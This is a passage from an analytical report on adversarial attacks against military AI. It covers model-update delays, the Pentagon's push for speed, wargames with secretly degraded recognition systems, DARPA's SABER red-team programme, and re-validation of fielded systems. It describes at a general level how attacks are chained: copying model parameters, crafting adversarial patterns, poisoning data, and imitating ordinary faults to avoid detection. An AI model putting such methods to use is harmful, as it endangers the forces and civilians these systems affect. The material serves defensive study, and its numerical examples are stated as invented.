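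Faster targeting also leaves less time to learn from a mistake. Semafor warns that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. If one target record in 200 is badly out of date, a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day will hit about five wrong ones before anyone has investigated the first. At 100 targets a day, the same five mistakes would be spread over ten days, and news of the first might prevent some of the others.

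### Why armed forces update slowly

Organisations recover from a surprise more slowly when their work assumes that their equipment will stay the same. Armed forces usually buy a system to a fixed specification, with a contract for years of support. If the enemy introduces a vehicle that the specification does not mention, updating a detector to recognise it may require a new contract. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) quotes an Atlantic Council report that called the US acquisition system "ill-suited to the rapid tempo of modern technological innovation".

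Security accreditation causes further delay. Before software can run on a military network, officials examine it and grant an authorisation to operate. They normally approve a particular version, and a retrained model is a new version. This makes sense for ordinary software, because a change can open a security hole and an unchanged program usually keeps doing its job. But a recognition model may stop doing its job even if nobody changes it. West and colleagues describe how, in Australia, a unit that finds a fault in a model usually cannot fix it without starting several stages of certification.

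Even a model that needs no retraining can take a long time to deploy. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make the language model GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret work.

The supplier may also control what the army needs to repair a model. The army may have bought the parameters θ in a sealed package while the manufacturer kept the training data D and the code. Soldiers could then photograph a new kind of camouflage but be unable to retrain the model to recognise it. West and colleagues want Australia to ban such closed designs and to hold the development tools itself. Manufacturers have reason to resist, because they can hardly vouch for a model that someone else has altered.

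New training data are scarce even when drones record video every day, because secrecy rules, low-bandwidth radio links and incompatible formats can keep the recordings from the engineers. The most useful pictures are also the hardest to find. An operator can see the mistake when a detector wrongly marks a barn as a tank, but when the detector misses a tank it marks nothing, and somebody has to discover later that the picture contained one. The Australian forces have no uniformed specialists for this work, and West and colleagues add that there is no equivalent civilian trade to recruit from.

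Past success gives people a reason to put off looking for faults. Suppose a detector has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and then the enemy changes its camouflage and the detector is right in only 20 of the next 50. Its overall accuracy falls from 95 to 92 per cent, which looks like bad luck, but its accuracy over the last 50 cases is only 40 per cent. An operator who judges the system by its overall record will therefore keep trusting it long after it has stopped working.

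Electronic warfare shows that the other obstacles can be avoided. Australia already has a unit that prepares new data files for military aircraft when an enemy's radar signals change, and West and colleagues propose a similar unit for autonomous systems. The comparison is imperfect because adding an entry for a new radar should leave the others unchanged, whereas retraining a neural network can change its answers about objects it previously recognised well.

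### A simple model of delay

The cost of slow updating depends on how fast the opponent changes. Suppose the opponent adopts a new method every T weeks, and the defender needs L weeks to field an update that counters it. The system is outdated for the first L weeks of each cycle, so

share of time outdated = L / T, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose T is 8 weeks. A system that takes 6 weeks to update is then outdated 75 per cent of the time, and one that takes 2 weeks is outdated 25 per cent of the time. The detector in the earlier invented example found 95 per cent of familiar vehicles and 40 per cent of altered ones. If the enemy alters every vehicle at the start of each cycle, that detector would find an average of 54 per cent of vehicles with the 6-week update and 81 per cent with the 2-week update.

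In this model, shortening the update time (L) helps only once L falls below the time between the opponent's changes (T). If an update takes 26 weeks and the opponent changes every 8, the system is always outdated. Cutting the update time to 13 weeks would be an achievement for the staff, but each update would still arrive after the opponent had changed again.

L must include all the time between the opponent's change and the defender's working update, including noticing the failure, collecting and labelling pictures, retraining, testing, accreditation and delivery. An organisation that cuts retraining from three weeks to one day but needs seven weeks for the other steps reduces L from ten weeks to just over seven. If the opponent changes every eight weeks (T = 8), the organisation's system is still outdated nearly 90 per cent of the time.

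Real opponents don't keep to a timetable. One who is satisfied with a method may keep using it until the defender has countered it, and then need S weeks to find and field another. Each cycle then lasts L + S weeks, and

share of time outdated = L / (L + S)

If S is 4, an update time (L) of 6 weeks gives 60 per cent and 3 weeks gives 43 per cent. Every reduction in L now helps, even a small one when updating is very slow. Faster updating also makes the opponent change its methods more often, which takes money and training time.

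Both versions assume that an update works completely and does no harm elsewhere. The Go experiments described earlier give reason to doubt the first assumption, because attackers often found a variation that beat the retrained program.

### Update times in Ukraine and in Project AMMO

The best-known fast update in Ukraine came in mid-2022, when soldiers and volunteer engineers retrained a drone's recognition model within days of encountering new Russian camouflage. If the update took five days and the Russians had changed their camouflage every eight weeks, the drones would have been outdated about 9 per cent of the time. West and colleagues take this episode from a news report and a CSIS study, and a single case does not show how long Ukrainian updates usually take.

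West and colleagues also regard the episode as a warning, because nobody was responsible for checking the volunteers' work, and units that each found their own engineers could have ended up with incompatible versions. They want armed forces to keep the speed but give the work to an authorised unit, which would aim to produce, check and deliver an update within 24 to 72 hours. Three days is about 5 per cent of eight weeks.

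Changing hardware can be quicker still if engineers have designed for it. West and colleagues describe a NATO exercise in which jamming cut the radio links to a group of robotic vehicles. Technicians fitted an optical link and radios that used other frequencies, and the vehicles were ready for the next day's mission. The overnight change was possible because the parts were interchangeable and already on hand. A new recognition model also needs pictures of something the force may have seen only once.

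The US Navy's Project AMMO updates the recognition models of underwater drones that search the seabed for mines with sonar. The Navy began it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy used the new tools at an exercise in autumn 2023 and cut the time for a model update by 97 per cent. An update that had taken six months would then take five or six days. Verdict, a trade publication, cites DIU and puts the new time at "a few days".

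Suppliers' figures for update times vary. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* gives six days for retraining and six for deployment, while an older customer story about the same company gives two weeks for each. Latent AI, another supplier, claims that updates became 18 times faster, which would cut six months to about ten days.

| Account | Stage | Before | After |
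|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Daily | Model update | 6 months | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab, strategy article | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, strategy article | Deployment to drones | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, customer story | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, customer story | Deployment to drones | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Latent AI | Model update | Not given | 18 times faster |

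The figures may differ because they come from different dates or measure different stages, but the difference affects the result. If deployment starts only when retraining is finished, the shorter pair of figures adds up to 12 days and the longer pair to four weeks. Against an opponent who changes every eight weeks, the system would be outdated for 21 or 50 per cent of the time, respectively. If it also took three weeks to notice the change and collect new sonar data, the shares would rise to 59 and 88 per cent. The old arrangement took 18 months in all, so the system would have been outdated all the time.

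Mines probably change more slowly than drones. A navy may encounter a new seabed whenever it sails to a new area, but an enemy is unlikely to redesign its mines every eight weeks. AMMO's present speed could therefore be enough for its own task but too slow for a drone unit in Ukraine.

The improvement is credible. Several accounts agree on its rough size, though they all go back to the Navy, DIU or the suppliers. Part of it is simple to explain, because the Navy can now send a new model to a drone by remote link when the drone surfaces, as gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy* describes. The article also reports that the AI tools let the Navy use ten fewer sailors on missions that are now two days shorter. None of the published figures compares how many mines the drones found before and after an update, so they measure the Navy's speed, not the benefit of the new models.

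Domino Data Lab also says the project made these gains while meeting strict accreditation requirements. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the claim is right, a navy can cut the time an update takes from months to days without abandoning the checks. The Pentagon has since become less patient with those checks.

### The Pentagon's push for speed

Hegseth set out the new policy in a Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum dated 9 January. It orders the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. It lists test and evaluation, along with authorisations to operate, among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Program leaders must report how fast they deploy. The policy rests on the judgement,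 stated in the memorandum, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called the barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The delay model supports this claim. A system that is always one method behind the enemy can get people killed, as a faulty one can, and an office that records only faults will underestimate the harm caused by waiting. The memorandum also addresses some causes of inertia. It requires designs that let other companies replace components without the main contractor's help, and officials who refuse a data request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A rule like the one on data requests might have helped connect the 2019 note about Minab with the targeting database.

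The 30-day rule is less obviously a defence against surprise, because it follows the suppliers' release schedule. A new commercial model may be better at summarising reports and still have been trained on no pictures of the netting that an enemy began using last week. The memorandum's aim of gathering operators' feedback within days is more relevant to that problem. Its goal of pushing updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" is the same as keeping L below T. But if program leaders are judged mainly by how quickly they deploy, they have little reason to spend a week testing whether an update is better than the version it replaces.

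Critics of fast updating reply that it lets untested faults into the field. Whether the speed is worth it depends on how common the faults are. Suppose that T is 8 weeks, that an untested update takes one week and a tested one three, and that a faulty update is useless until the next cycle. If q is the chance of a fault, the system works properly for a share of the time equal to

(1 − L/T) × (1 − q)

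If testing cuts the chance of a fault from 20 to 5 per cent, untested updates still do better, at 70 per cent against 59 for tested ones. If 40 per cent of untested updates are faulty, their share falls to about 53 per cent and testing is the better choice. The two options are equal when about 32 per cent of untested updates are faulty. These numbers are invented, and neither side has published real ones.

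The calculation overstates the case for untested updates because it assumes that a faulty update is no worse than an outdated one. An outdated detector may miss opportunities to strike newly camouflaged tanks, but a faulty update that marks ambulances as tanks may kill people. If every drone receives that update on the same night, they will all make the same mistake. Fast retraining also lets an opponent who stages scenes for the cameras influence the next model sooner. Fast updates are therefore easier to justify for a mine-hunting drone whose findings sailors review than for software that chooses what to strike.

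The Minab case complicates the arguments both for and against faster updating. The Pentagon used a recent commercial language model on targets from a 1980s database without updating the records. Correcting them sooner would probably have saved the school. But haste also left less time for the reviews that might have exposed the error, and staff reportedly ignored alerts, the kind of check that looks like an obstacle when a deadline is close.

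To save time without giving up the checks, West and colleagues propose that officials decide in advance which changes a unit may make, such as retraining an approved type of model within set limits. The unit would test each update in a local simulation before installing it. Most of the approval would then be finished before the enemy changed anything. If a surprise required a new kind of sensor or model, the force would still have to wait for approval or accept the risk of using it without full approval.

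## What wargames and red-team exercises reveal

Officials can approve a change in advance only if someone has imagined the surprise that would call for it. Wargames, in which people make decisions against a thinking opponent in a simulated conflict, are one way to find such surprises. The players on the enemy's side choose what to attack, and the other players show how a staff might respond. The game cannot show whether the attack would work, because nobody has to fool a real camera. Red teams can test this by attacking an actual vehicle or drone and measuring how much worse it performs. But their exercises don't show whether an enemy would choose that attack or how a commander would respond.

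Wargames and red-team exercises can each supply information the other lacks. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes how experts at the US Naval War College agree beforehand on the odds of common engagements and put them in tables for the umpires. A red team could supply similar odds for attacks on AI. In turn, if enemy players in several wargames attack the radio link instead of the recognition model, the red team has a reason to spend more time on the link.

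### A wargame with a secretly degraded system

An exercise about AI may not test how people cope when their own AI goes wrong. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) describes a half-day game at the Pentagon in which an enemy used AI to attack networks faster than people could respond. To study adversarial manipulation, organisers have to give players a faulty AI without telling them what is wrong with it. The design below is invented for illustration and follows the pattern that Compton and colleagues describe, in which two sides plan and write orders and umpires decide what happens.

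Blue, the side with the AI, has a commander, an intelligence officer, a targeting officer and an operator for the recognition system. Red has a commander and an adviser who knows how such systems fail. The umpires keep the only accurate map. A technician sits with them and controls what appears on Blue's display, while observers sit with Blue and take notes.

Deciding what to tell Blue is hard. If the organisers say the game is about attacks on AI, Blue will suspect every output. If they promise that the system works, the players will trust them less next time. They can instead tell everyone that equipment may fail or come under attack, as in any war, and hand out a test report in which the system found 92 per cent of vehicles.

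The organisers also need several Blue teams to play the same situation separately. Some get a sound system, some get one with an ordinary fault, such as a badly adjusted camera, and the rest get one that Red has attacked with new camouflage. The fault and the attack both lower the detection rate from 92 to 20 per cent. Including sound systems keeps the organisers from mistaking a team that distrusts everything for an alert one, and including ordinary faults lets them tell whether players recognised an attack or only noticed that something was wrong.

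During the game, the umpires use injects, which are prepared messages or events that reach the players at set times.

| Hour | What a Blue team with a degraded system receives | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The display shows few vehicles in a wood where Blue expected a brigade | Whether anyone asks why |
| 2 | A patrol reports engine noise from the wood | Whether the team believes the patrol or the display |
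| 3 | The manufacturer mentions that it sent out a software update last night | Which cause the team names, and how sure it is |
| 4 | An ally asks whether Blue's systems are working normally | Whether the team shares its doubts |
| 5 | Artillery opens fire from the wood | Whether the team had already switched to another source |

The first four injects are consistent with either a fault or an attack. Blue receives stronger evidence, such as the original camera images, only if someone asks for it. Teams whose system is working properly get the same messages, but their display shows most of the brigade.

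When Blue sends a drone over the wood, the umpires look up the chance that the system will mark each vehicle, then roll dice, and the technician displays the result. Compton and colleagues would let computer models help prepare the tables and work out which sensors can detect what. They prefer to have people make the rulings, because players can question a person's reasoning but often accept a model's output. This matters especially here because the organisers want to observe how readily players accept a machine's output.

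Red should be free to abandon the camouflage and cut the radio link instead, and its reasons for doing so would be among the game's most useful findings. But if Red's choice varied, the Blue teams would face different problems and the organisers could not compare their results. The organisers could run a free game first to learn what Red prefers, then hold Red's choice constant for the comparison.

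Observers should record how long players take to doubt the system after its first wrong output, and how long they then take to change orders. At set times, each player should privately write down how likely an attack is, before the commander's opinion influences the others. Observers should also count how often a team rejects correct output. They should record the discussion as well, since Compton and colleagues consider the players' conversations more valuable than the umpires' rulings.

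### Telling a fault from an attack

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry, analysed five scenarios to illustrate how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure could affect relations between states. It found that people will struggle to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction, and that this confusion can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. The Atlantic Council study similarly concluded that as AI systems become more complex, they will have more accidents, and interference will be harder to distinguish from failure.

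A brittle model gives an attacker cover because it often fails without being attacked. In an invented example, a staff thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a sudden drop in detections is an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. Engineers then find a pattern of errors that follows 60 per cent of attacks and 30 per cent of faults. This doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or about 33 per cent. If the attacker has deliberately imitated a common fault, the pattern is equally likely in both cases and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. To go from 20 to 90 per cent, the staff would need evidence 36 times as likely after an attack as after a fault. A captured decoy might be strong enough evidence, but a log of falling scores probably would not be.

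The staff would still have to find out who was responsible. RAND Europe expects this to get harder as non-state groups acquire the methods, because there will be more suspects.

Staff who mistake an attack for a fault may keep using the system. They may also make the opposite mistake and retaliate against a country that did nothing. Working out which it is also takes time. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Over two turns, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members while criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they debated what they faced instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. The scenario was civilian,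 but a military headquarters that bought a recognition system it couldn't inspect would depend on its supplier in much the same way.

When an AI system fails, a staff can switch to a fallback, save the original data and warn other units before it knows whether anyone attacked the system, because these steps make sense either way. Retaliation has to wait for better evidence, so a wargame should record whether players treat it as a separate decision.

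RAND Europe recommends fallback options, reviews after serious incidents, and clear red lines and communication channels with opponents. A channel may not establish who was responsible for an incident, since an innocent government and a guilty one would both deny responsibility. But a government could use the channel to explain why its forces had gone on alert while it investigated.

### Paths to escalation

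A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. RAND Europe's five scenarios suggest that attacks on AI could weaken this stability in several ways. Adversarial AI may favour the attacker over the defender. The belief that a country's AI is vulnerable can also make its defence less credible to allies and opponents, even if the belief is false. An opponent might therefore benefit from falsely claiming to have planted a backdoor, because current detection methods could not completely disprove the claim.

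The gravest danger comes from networks that carry both conventional and nuclear command messages. An attacker who meant to disrupt only conventional forces could accidentally disrupt nuclear command, and the victim might see this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) describes other ways AI outside nuclear weapon systems could influence nuclear escalation. AI can shorten the time for decisions, and its opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting. Autonomous weapons that could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces may also make that opponent doubt its ability to retaliate.

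The Atlantic Council's workshop was more reassuring about deliberate escalation. Participants in the off-the-record workshop ranked responses to an imagined mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They thought it politically unacceptable for NATO to use the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion against drones over its own territory. The study concludes that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, and that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold.

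This is compatible with the warnings from RAND Europe and SIPRI, because people who would never choose a nuclear response in a workshop could still misread a failed sensor in a crisis. The Atlantic Council study also says that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for miscalculation. But its participants ranked responses to an enemy that used AI, so the ranking does not show what they would do if somebody had manipulated NATO's AI and they were unsure who. The five scenarios were chosen to illustrate possible effects, so they cannot show how likely those effects are.

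### Practising when to overrule a machine

The Atlantic Council study calls people the most vulnerable element of AI, partly because they may lose skills they hand over to machines. According to Defense One, the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily similarly warned in April 2025 that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in a system's training data. The proposed remedy is to add deception to simulations and hold wargames in which operators practise spotting and overriding bad advice.

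In a later proposal, instructors would note when officers overrule a wrong algorithm and ask them why, because an officer who rejects bad advice by luck may accept similar advice the next day. Defense One treats this training as already under way, but most of the detail comes from articles that recommend it, and there are no figures for how often officers caught the errors.

If the machine gives bad advice in every game, officers may just learn to reject it. A US Air Force experiment suggests they could then miss out on faster and often better plans. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports that AI tools produced battle plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the human plans, 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best AI tools. Comparing the best tools with the overall human result favours the AI, but an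 officer who saw those figures would still have good reason to trust the machine.

An attacker could exploit that trust by corrupting one important plan and leaving the rest alone. An officer who checked every plan by writing another from scratch would lose the 19 minutes the machine was meant to save, and the second plan might well be worse. Training should therefore include quick checks, such as asking whether a plan depends on a target that only one sensor has reported. The games should mix sound and corrupted plans, as in the proposed test of intelligence reviewers.

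### SABER's combined attacks

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to measure how well attacks work on real systems under battlefield conditions. Bastian's solicitation to companies describes laboratory results as an upper bound on what attackers could achieve, because researchers often control the model's input exactly and know all its parameters. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says that researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks.

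SABER combines physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic attacks. One attack can make the next possible. For example, intruders might copy a model's parameters, engineers could use them to design an adversarial pattern, and someone would then have to place the pattern in view of a vehicle that uses the model. If these three steps had hypothetical success rates of 50, 40 and 60 per cent, each given that the earlier steps had worked, the whole chain would succeed 12 per cent of the time. A laboratory study that began with the parameters and pasted the pattern into the image would measure only the second step's 40 per cent rate.

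The red team gets no passwords, model parameters or ready-made backdoors in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team will work with different levels of knowledge about the system, from white-box to "hidden-box". Comparing the levels should show how much protection secrecy gives, which Zhang and colleagues could measure only on a small laboratory classifier. DARPA will also test poisoned data pipelines but, as would be the case for an attacker in a war, the red team has no guarantee that the developers will train on any particular poisoned data.

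In SABER, an attack counts only if it works through the AI. The rules prohibit seizing the vehicle's steering directly or launching a cyberattack on the command post. These limits help isolate the risk that AI adds, but a real enemy would use whichever route was easiest, so SABER will not measure the vehicle's total vulnerability. It also excludes large language models, so its results will have little bearing on the headquarters software described earlier.

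SABER's two exercises last nine months each, with week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. DARPA planned to hold the ground-vehicle exercise near Seattle and the drone exercise at West Point, New York. The red team tries to slow the ground vehicle down and to make the drones fail in reconnaissance and strike missions. DARPA will also consider any harm to the decisions of the person supervising the system.

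The two machines pose different problems for an attacker. According to Bastian's briefing, the ground vehicle follows predictable paths, so the red team can guess where to place an object, but the object may have to deceive several kinds of sensor. The drone has fewer sensors but can approach from any direction. An attack that worked on both would be stronger evidence of a general weakness than one that worked on only one of them.

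So far there are contracts but no published results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, which would put the ground-vehicle exercise between March and November 2026. The announcement dates suggest that work may have begun later.

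The programme involves secret information, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the results may never be fully public. A lack of published results would therefore not mean that the attacks had failed.

### What SABER's metric rewards

DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness with

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1. R rises when an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less.

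Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, and that T and C are both 0.4. An attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.6 and R is 1 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.0. If a better attack cuts the speed to 8 kilometres an hour, P falls to 0.4 and R rises to 1 / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5.

This is an increase of 25 per cent. DARPA wants R to be 10 per cent above the baseline in month three, 20 per cent in month six and 40 per cent in month nine. The better attack would therefore meet the month-six target but not the month-nine target. The table compares R with other ways of scoring, using the same weights.

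| Invented case | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline attack | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| More damaging attack | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Same damage as the baseline, but faster and cheaper | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| No attack at all | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Vehicle stopped completely, at the greatest time and cost | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The red team could reach its final target of 2.8 without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be progress, because an enemy can use a quick, cheap attack more often. But with these weights, doing nothing scores as well as either cutting the vehicle's speed by 40 per cent or stopping it completely at the greatest time and cost. A commander would need to see P, T and C separately to know what the attack did.

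DARPA may also change the weights between exercises, in which case nobody could fairly compare R for the vehicle with R for the drones. Bastian's slides list the drones' failure rate as their performance under attack, which, taken literally, would make P rise and R fall as more missions failed. The solicitation avoids this problem by using the same performance measure with and without the attack.

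Even a real rise in R would not show that the new tools caused it. SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with these tools can assess a system better than one without them. But by month nine, the team will also have had months to study the same vehicle. DARPA could separate the effect of the tools from the effect of this experience by repeating some runs in month nine with the tools from month one.

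### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

In 2025, researchers reported that defences which had done well against fixed sets of attacks failed once attackers adapted to them. The same thing happened in the Go experiments, where KataGo learned to beat particular attacks and then lost to newly trained ones. A fixed test shows whether engineers have dealt with the attacks on a list, and engineers who know the list while they build the defence may deal with little else.

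If a defence stops 95 of 100 known attacks, an attacker who picks one at random has a 5 per cent chance of success. If each new attempt also had an independent 5 per cent chance, the attacker would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 59. A skilled attacker should need fewer attempts, because each failure reveals something about the defence.

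An attacker rarely gets that many attempts against a guarded military system, so the 2025 finding is most worrying for systems that an opponent can query freely, copy or capture.

In an adaptive test, attackers design new attacks against a defence after its developers have finished it. The attackers learn how the defence works and get a fixed amount of time and computing power. The test measures how much effort a successful attack takes, which is more useful than a pass or a fail.

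SABER has some of these features. Its red team learns from each experiment, and DARPA measures how much computing the team uses. The red team will share feedback, but it won't go back and forth with the developers, and the programme doesn't aim to improve their defences. SABER should therefore show how attackers improve against a system, but not how long its defenders would take to catch up.

A red team's failure is weaker evidence than its success. If an attack fails in all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and attacks that the team didn't think of remain untested. One clear success proves that the weakness exists, and engineers can add the attack to their regular tests.

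### Assumptions, probabilities and false confidence

A common objection to wargames is that their findings only repeat their designers' assumptions. *Are You REDy?* cites Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise that cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members. The enemy commander, Paul Van Riper, won major victories in the opening hours with unconventional tactics. The organisers then restarted the exercise and restricted his forces so that the US side would win. The exercise shows that an opponent who is free to choose his own tactics can expose a bad assumption, but also that organisers can discard the lesson.

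Chinese wargames have had a similar fault. *The wargaming signalling paradox* (Ruzic, 2026) cites Chinese military sources from 2017 acknowledging that the PLA used its own methods to simulate its enemies. Officers who train against such an opponent may learn to fight a force like the PLA rather than its actual enemies.

The German military project GhostPlay tries to avoid scripted enemies by letting simulated forces learn tactics as they play each other. In its simulations, attacking drones that flew low and slow beat an automated air-defence gun in 4 of 10 missions, and drones that also coordinated their attacks won in 8 of 10. These figures come from *Are You REDy?*, which the project's sponsor funded, and they do not show that the tactics would work in combat. A learning opponent can still use only what the simulator contains. If the simulator does not include the training data for the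 gun's recognition model, for example, the opponent cannot learn to poison it.

Human players have more freedom, but they too miss things. Admiral Chester Nimitz claimed that, because of pre-war games at the Naval War College, nothing in the war with Japan came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. His judgement was generous and made in hindsight, but the exception suggests that players can overlook a method because they would never use it themselves. A game about AI would benefit from Red players with different backgrounds, such as a camouflage specialist, a hacker and someone who labels training pictures.

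Critics are right that wargames cannot give probabilities, and Compton and colleagues agree. If three of six Blue teams noticed the attack in the invented game, the true rate for similar teams could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. More teams would narrow the range, but only for that scenario and that kind of player. Comparing sound, faulty and attacked systems would still help to show which evidence players asked for and which they ignored.

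Running a computer simulation 10,000 times reduces the margin of error to about one percentage point at most, but every run repeats the same assumptions about the enemy, so the added precision does not make those assumptions more reliable. Ruzic describes a 2025 study from the Beijing Institute of Technology that claimed drone swarms had a 90 per cent probability of success against air defences like Taiwan's. The simulated defenders followed fixed rules, so the figure is at best an estimate of how often the swarm would beat an enemy that could not adapt.

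Such figures can create false confidence. Compton and colleagues warn that detailed charts make a model's output look more scientific than its assumptions justify. Ruzic argues that publishing plans and wargame results makes this worse, because leaders struggle to back away from public commitments. The argument is plausible, but his main example is partly conjecture, since he infers the assumptions about Ukraine in Russia's wargames from how the invasion failed.

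If most Blue teams in a wargame noticed that an attack had degraded their AI, the result could overstate how often real operators would notice. Players who know they are being watched are probably more alert than a tired night shift, and a five-hour game gives them little time to get used to a system that is nearly always right. The organisers could check this by hiding a degraded system in a routine exercise several months later, when nobody expects one.

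## Re-validating fielded systems as they and the threat change

Re-validation means testing again whether a system is fit for its task after the system, its use or the threat has changed. Suppose a hidden test shows that a detector now misses most vehicles under a new type of netting. The force has to decide whether to keep using the detector, how to repair it, and which tests the repaired version must pass before troops receive it.

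Armed forces developed their testing for hardware. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes the classical sequence as design, build, test, certify and field, after which nobody changes the product. But a platform may stay in service for decades while its software changes within days or weeks. A vehicle certified in 2025 may have to run models trained on data from 2040, and repeating the whole certification for every new model would take too long.

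### The re-validation cycle

The table follows an invented drone detector through one cycle.

| Step | What the force does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the validated envelope | Writes down the conditions in which tests support the system | Daylight, below 300 metres, no netting: finds 92% of vehicles |
| 2. Monitor use | Compares a sample of results with the truth | Analysts check 50 known vehicles a day |
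| 3. Detect a change | Investigates when results leave the expected range | Misses double within a week |
| 4. Restrict or withdraw | Narrows the permitted uses or stops them | Drones may search woods but not attack there |
| 5. Collect and check new data | Gathers pictures, confirms labels and screens for poison | 600 pictures of netted vehicles from 12 places |
| 6. Update | Changes the model, the sensors or the procedure | Engineers retrain the detector |
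| 7. Retest | Runs old cases and new ones | 1,000 stored pictures and 59 field trials |
| 8. Release | Starts with a few units | Two platoons fly the new version for a week |
| 9. Keep the old version | Stores the model, settings and test results | Crews can reload the old model in ten minutes |

Re-validation starts with the envelope, the written list of conditions the system was validated for, because an operator cannot notice that a system has left conditions nobody recorded. "Suitable for battlefield use" is too vague to check. A crew can compare a list of specific heights, sensors, vehicle types and known camouflage with the conditions they face.

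Step 4, restriction, is probably the one units are most tempted to skip, because a repair may take weeks and the only choice until then seems to be between a faulty detector and none. Restriction is a compromise that keeps the detector in use for some tasks. In the example, crews can still search for vehicles in the open, as long as they know that the detector can no longer be trusted to show whether a wood is empty.

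Engineers might add a thermal camera instead of changing the model, or the commander might have a person check every picture of woodland. These updates also need a retest, because a second sensor can introduce its own errors and a tired analyst can miss as much as the software. After the release, the force has to revise the envelope to match what the new tests covered.

### What should trigger a retest

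The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon can need a new review by senior officials if the changes are substantial enough to put it outside the earlier approval. These can be changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, or targets, or to the countermeasures officials expect from an enemy.

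This rule does not cover a weapon that nobody has altered, even if the enemy changes its methods. A force should still retest the weapon when it learns of a new enemy method, including one found in a wargame. If enemy players in several games keep choosing the same trick, a real enemy may well choose it too. The games cannot show that the trick works, so the force should test the system against it rather than withdraw the system. If a red team then tries the trick on a real vehicle and detection falls from 92 to 50 per cent, the force has good reason to restrict the system immediately.

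A unit's working list of reasons to re-validate a system would be longer than the directive's. Engineers may fit a different camera, or a supplier may change the software around the model. Operators may put a detector to a new use, such as choosing targets with a program bought to count vehicles. The enemy may capture a drone with its model on board, which doesn't change the detector's accuracy on ordinary pictures but undermines any test that assumed attackers could not study the model. Setting a fixed date for re-validation is also useful, because an enemy can change its methods without the unit noticing.

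If every trigger started a full field trial, the unit would do little else, and its members might stop reporting small changes. A minor software patch could prompt only an automated overnight test, while a new enemy method would need a trial with real vehicles and netting.

### Drift detection with a cumulative sum

Monitoring produces a noisy series of numbers, and the unit has to tell a lasting change from a bad day. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a common method that adds up small deviations until chance is an unlikely explanation:

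S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

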